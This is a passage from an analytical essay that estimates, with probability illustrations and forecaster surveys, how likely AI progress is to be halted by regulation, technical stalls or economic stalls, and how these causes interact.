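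0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.018

or about 2%. In the first illustration, regulation would need a yearly rate of about 0.4%, not 2%, to produce the same share.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named two mistakes that lower the odds further. People leave out alternative routes to the same result, and they estimate the probability of each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

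Progress could also halt if rivals refused to join but stopped anyway because they depend on the leader's chips and ideas. If that happened in a tenth of the cases where they refused, the estimate would rise only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

Links between the steps make a much bigger difference. A disaster that persuaded Congress to act would also make it more likely that the law covered training, that China joined and that both countries kept to the deal. The table assumes a 20% chance of such a disaster. Each step has the same average probability as before, but is much more likely after a disaster than without one.

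| Step | Average | After a disaster | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government enacts a restriction | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.175 |
| It reaches training | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rivals join | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| It lasts | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| All four | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.004 |

The probability of a lasting halt is now 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.004, or about 7.5%, four times the original estimate. About 95% of that comes from the cases with a disaster. Even if the steps were perfectly correlated, the total could not exceed 30%, the probability of the least likely step.

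A 20% chance is probably too high for a disaster that could lead the US and Chinese governments to halt AI together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies overall chances of about 31% and 16%. But a power grid failure that killed 50 people would count as such an event, and it might not persuade the two governments to halt AI.

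The historical record gives a similar range. If there is a 30% chance of a serious attempt to stop progress toward human-level AI, and 10–25% of serious attempts to stop a technology this valuable succeed worldwide, the chance that regulation halts progress is 3–7.5%.

### Warning, duration, reversal and reach

The three causes would also produce different kinds of halt.

| | Regulatory halt | Technical stall | Economic stall |
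|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Days for an executive order, months or years for a law or treaty | Probably months of shrinking gains | Weeks in financial markets, longer in chip orders |
| Duration | From a few weeks to decades | Until someone finds a better method or supply recovers | Probably a few years |
| Reversal | Governments can lift it at any time | Nobody can schedule a discovery | Investors can return when prices fall |
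| Reach | Only countries that take part | Every developer that uses the same methods | Mostly developers that depend on outside money |

A developer might get less warning of a restriction than of a stall. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale. A halt across several countries would take much longer to arrange, and there may not be enough time. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* examines whether concern in the United States and China could rise enough, and soon enough, for a safety agreement to be useful. It forecasts at least a 40% chance that there would be time, but this figure doesn't measure how likely the countries are to reach an agreement.

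Arms-control treaties give some idea of how long an international halt might last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that START and New START limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons for decades until New START expired in 2026, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Two years would be too short to count as a halt in AI progress.

The number of chips made during a halt would affect how quickly AI progress recovers. Kokotajlo thinks that if governments stopped training but not chipmaking, developers could return with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. A crash would probably leave a much smaller surplus, because companies would have stopped buying chips. A technical stall could end abruptly if investors had kept funding new hardware, since one good idea might make a large stock of it far more useful.

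A technical obstacle would affect every country without enforcement, so of the three causes it could most easily stop progress everywhere. However, one laboratory could find a way past it and keep the method secret. In an economic stall, Alphabet and state programmes would continue, at least for a while.

### How one cause changes the others

Rapid progress makes regulation more likely because it gives people more to fear. In a 2025 Metaculus forecast, the 52 participants gave a 30% chance of American compute restrictions before 2050 if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, but only 15% if they did not. However, some of that 30% must cover restrictions imposed after machines had reached human level, which would be too late to stop progress towards it.

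Suppose AI progress doubles both the arrival rate in the first illustration, to 0.30, and the rate of regulation, to 0.04. Regulation then comes first in 10% of cases, about the same as in the original illustration. If the same progress showed that current methods could still improve a lot, the rate for technical stalls might fall to 0.01. Regulation would then come first in 11% of cases, economic stalls in 8% and technical stalls in 3%. With fast progress, regulation can therefore become the most likely kind of halt, even though human-level AI usually arrives before any halt.

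Layoffs would add to the pressure to regulate, but forecasters don't expect them to be sudden. The Metaculus forecast, based on only 11 people's predictions, was a 6% chance that employment in American finance, insurance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any month before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists warned that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, so the pressure might grow faster than legislatures could respond.

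A stall would reduce the pressure for regulation. If models stopped improving, voters would have less reason to fear superhuman systems, and companies would eventually run out of jobs that existing AI could take. Legislators would probably turn to other issues. But a stall would also leave AI companies with less money to lobby against a bill already under discussion, and a law they failed to stop might remain in force after progress resumed.

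Regulation could also cause an economic stall. A frontier developer has to pay for its data centres whether or not officials let it release the model it trained in them. If approval took an extra six months, the developer's revenue would arrive late while its interest payments continued, and lenders might refuse to fund the next site. If a licensing law stopped no training runs directly but doubled the yearly rate of economic stalls from 0.03 to 0.06, the share of outcomes that begin with an economic stall would rise from 13% to 23%.

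But restrictions don't always hurt an industry's finances. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies spent less competing with one another. A compute limit that applied equally to all frontier developers could similarly help their finances by cutting their largest expense, as long as customers kept paying for existing models.

### Why regulation might rank first

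Regulation could be the most likely cause of a halt because a government can order development to stop completely, whereas shortages and falling investment usually only slow it. In the first illustration, the rates for technical and economic stalls include long slowdowns, but the rate for regulation covers only halts. If fewer than a third of those stalls stopped progress entirely, regulation would cause more halts than the other two causes combined.

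The record of people who predicted technical stalls also supports this ranking. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that researchers had overcome every barrier named so far within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but that this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. However, he may remember the failed predictions better than the accurate ones. Self-driving cars, for example, took far longer than their developers promised.

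An economic stall looks less likely if revenue keeps growing. Metaculus showed a 70% chance that the top two AI companies' annualised revenue would exceed $1 trillion in 2030, but only nine people had made a forecast. In the larger panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists saw a bubble in the high valuations and the rush to build data centres, while others expected AI agents to let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people.

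People could also support a halt for different reasons. Scher and colleagues argue that it would reduce mass unemployment, misuse of powerful AI and instability between countries, as well as the risk of losing control. Wider support could make a halt through regulation more likely, but it wouldn't affect the chance of a technical stall. A disaster could unite all these groups within weeks, and that possibility accounted for nearly all the chance of a lasting halt in the second illustration.

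### Why regulation might rank last

Regulation is the only one of the three causes that requires governments to agree. A technical stall affects China whether or not its leaders want to slow down, but a regulatory halt needs their cooperation or enough pressure to force it, and terms that persuade one side may be unacceptable to the other. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the deal protected a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't settle that disagreement, because it is about who ends up with the advantage.

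Officials may not even try to bargain over limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions against treating the two countries' talks as an arms-control negotiation. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members would exist before 2029, and Metaculus lists American opposition to international oversight among the main reasons for doubt. Such a body would be much easier to create than a joint halt.

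A frightened government also has options other than halting AI research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement asked why the US government wouldn't take over the companies, since a president who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. That would be a drastic intervention, but the government might continue the research. Governments may also restrict the use of AI without restricting its development, for example by barring hospitals from using AI doctors that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats regulation as a very strong reason to think AI could take more than three years to spread through the economy after it reaches human level.

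Timing adds to the difficulty, because by the time voters are frightened enough to demand a halt, there may be only a year or two left to pass a law and negotiate with China. If the steps in the second illustration are independent, regulation would halt progress at a rate of about 0.4% a year. At that rate, it would cause more halts than technical and economic stalls combined only if fewer than one in 15 of those stalls stopped progress completely.

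Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it, partly because slowing the leading country would also slow Chinese developers. That effect would make it easier for the United States to act first, but available estimates suggest that China would still catch up in about a year if the United States stopped completely. The two governments would therefore have about a year to reach a deal.
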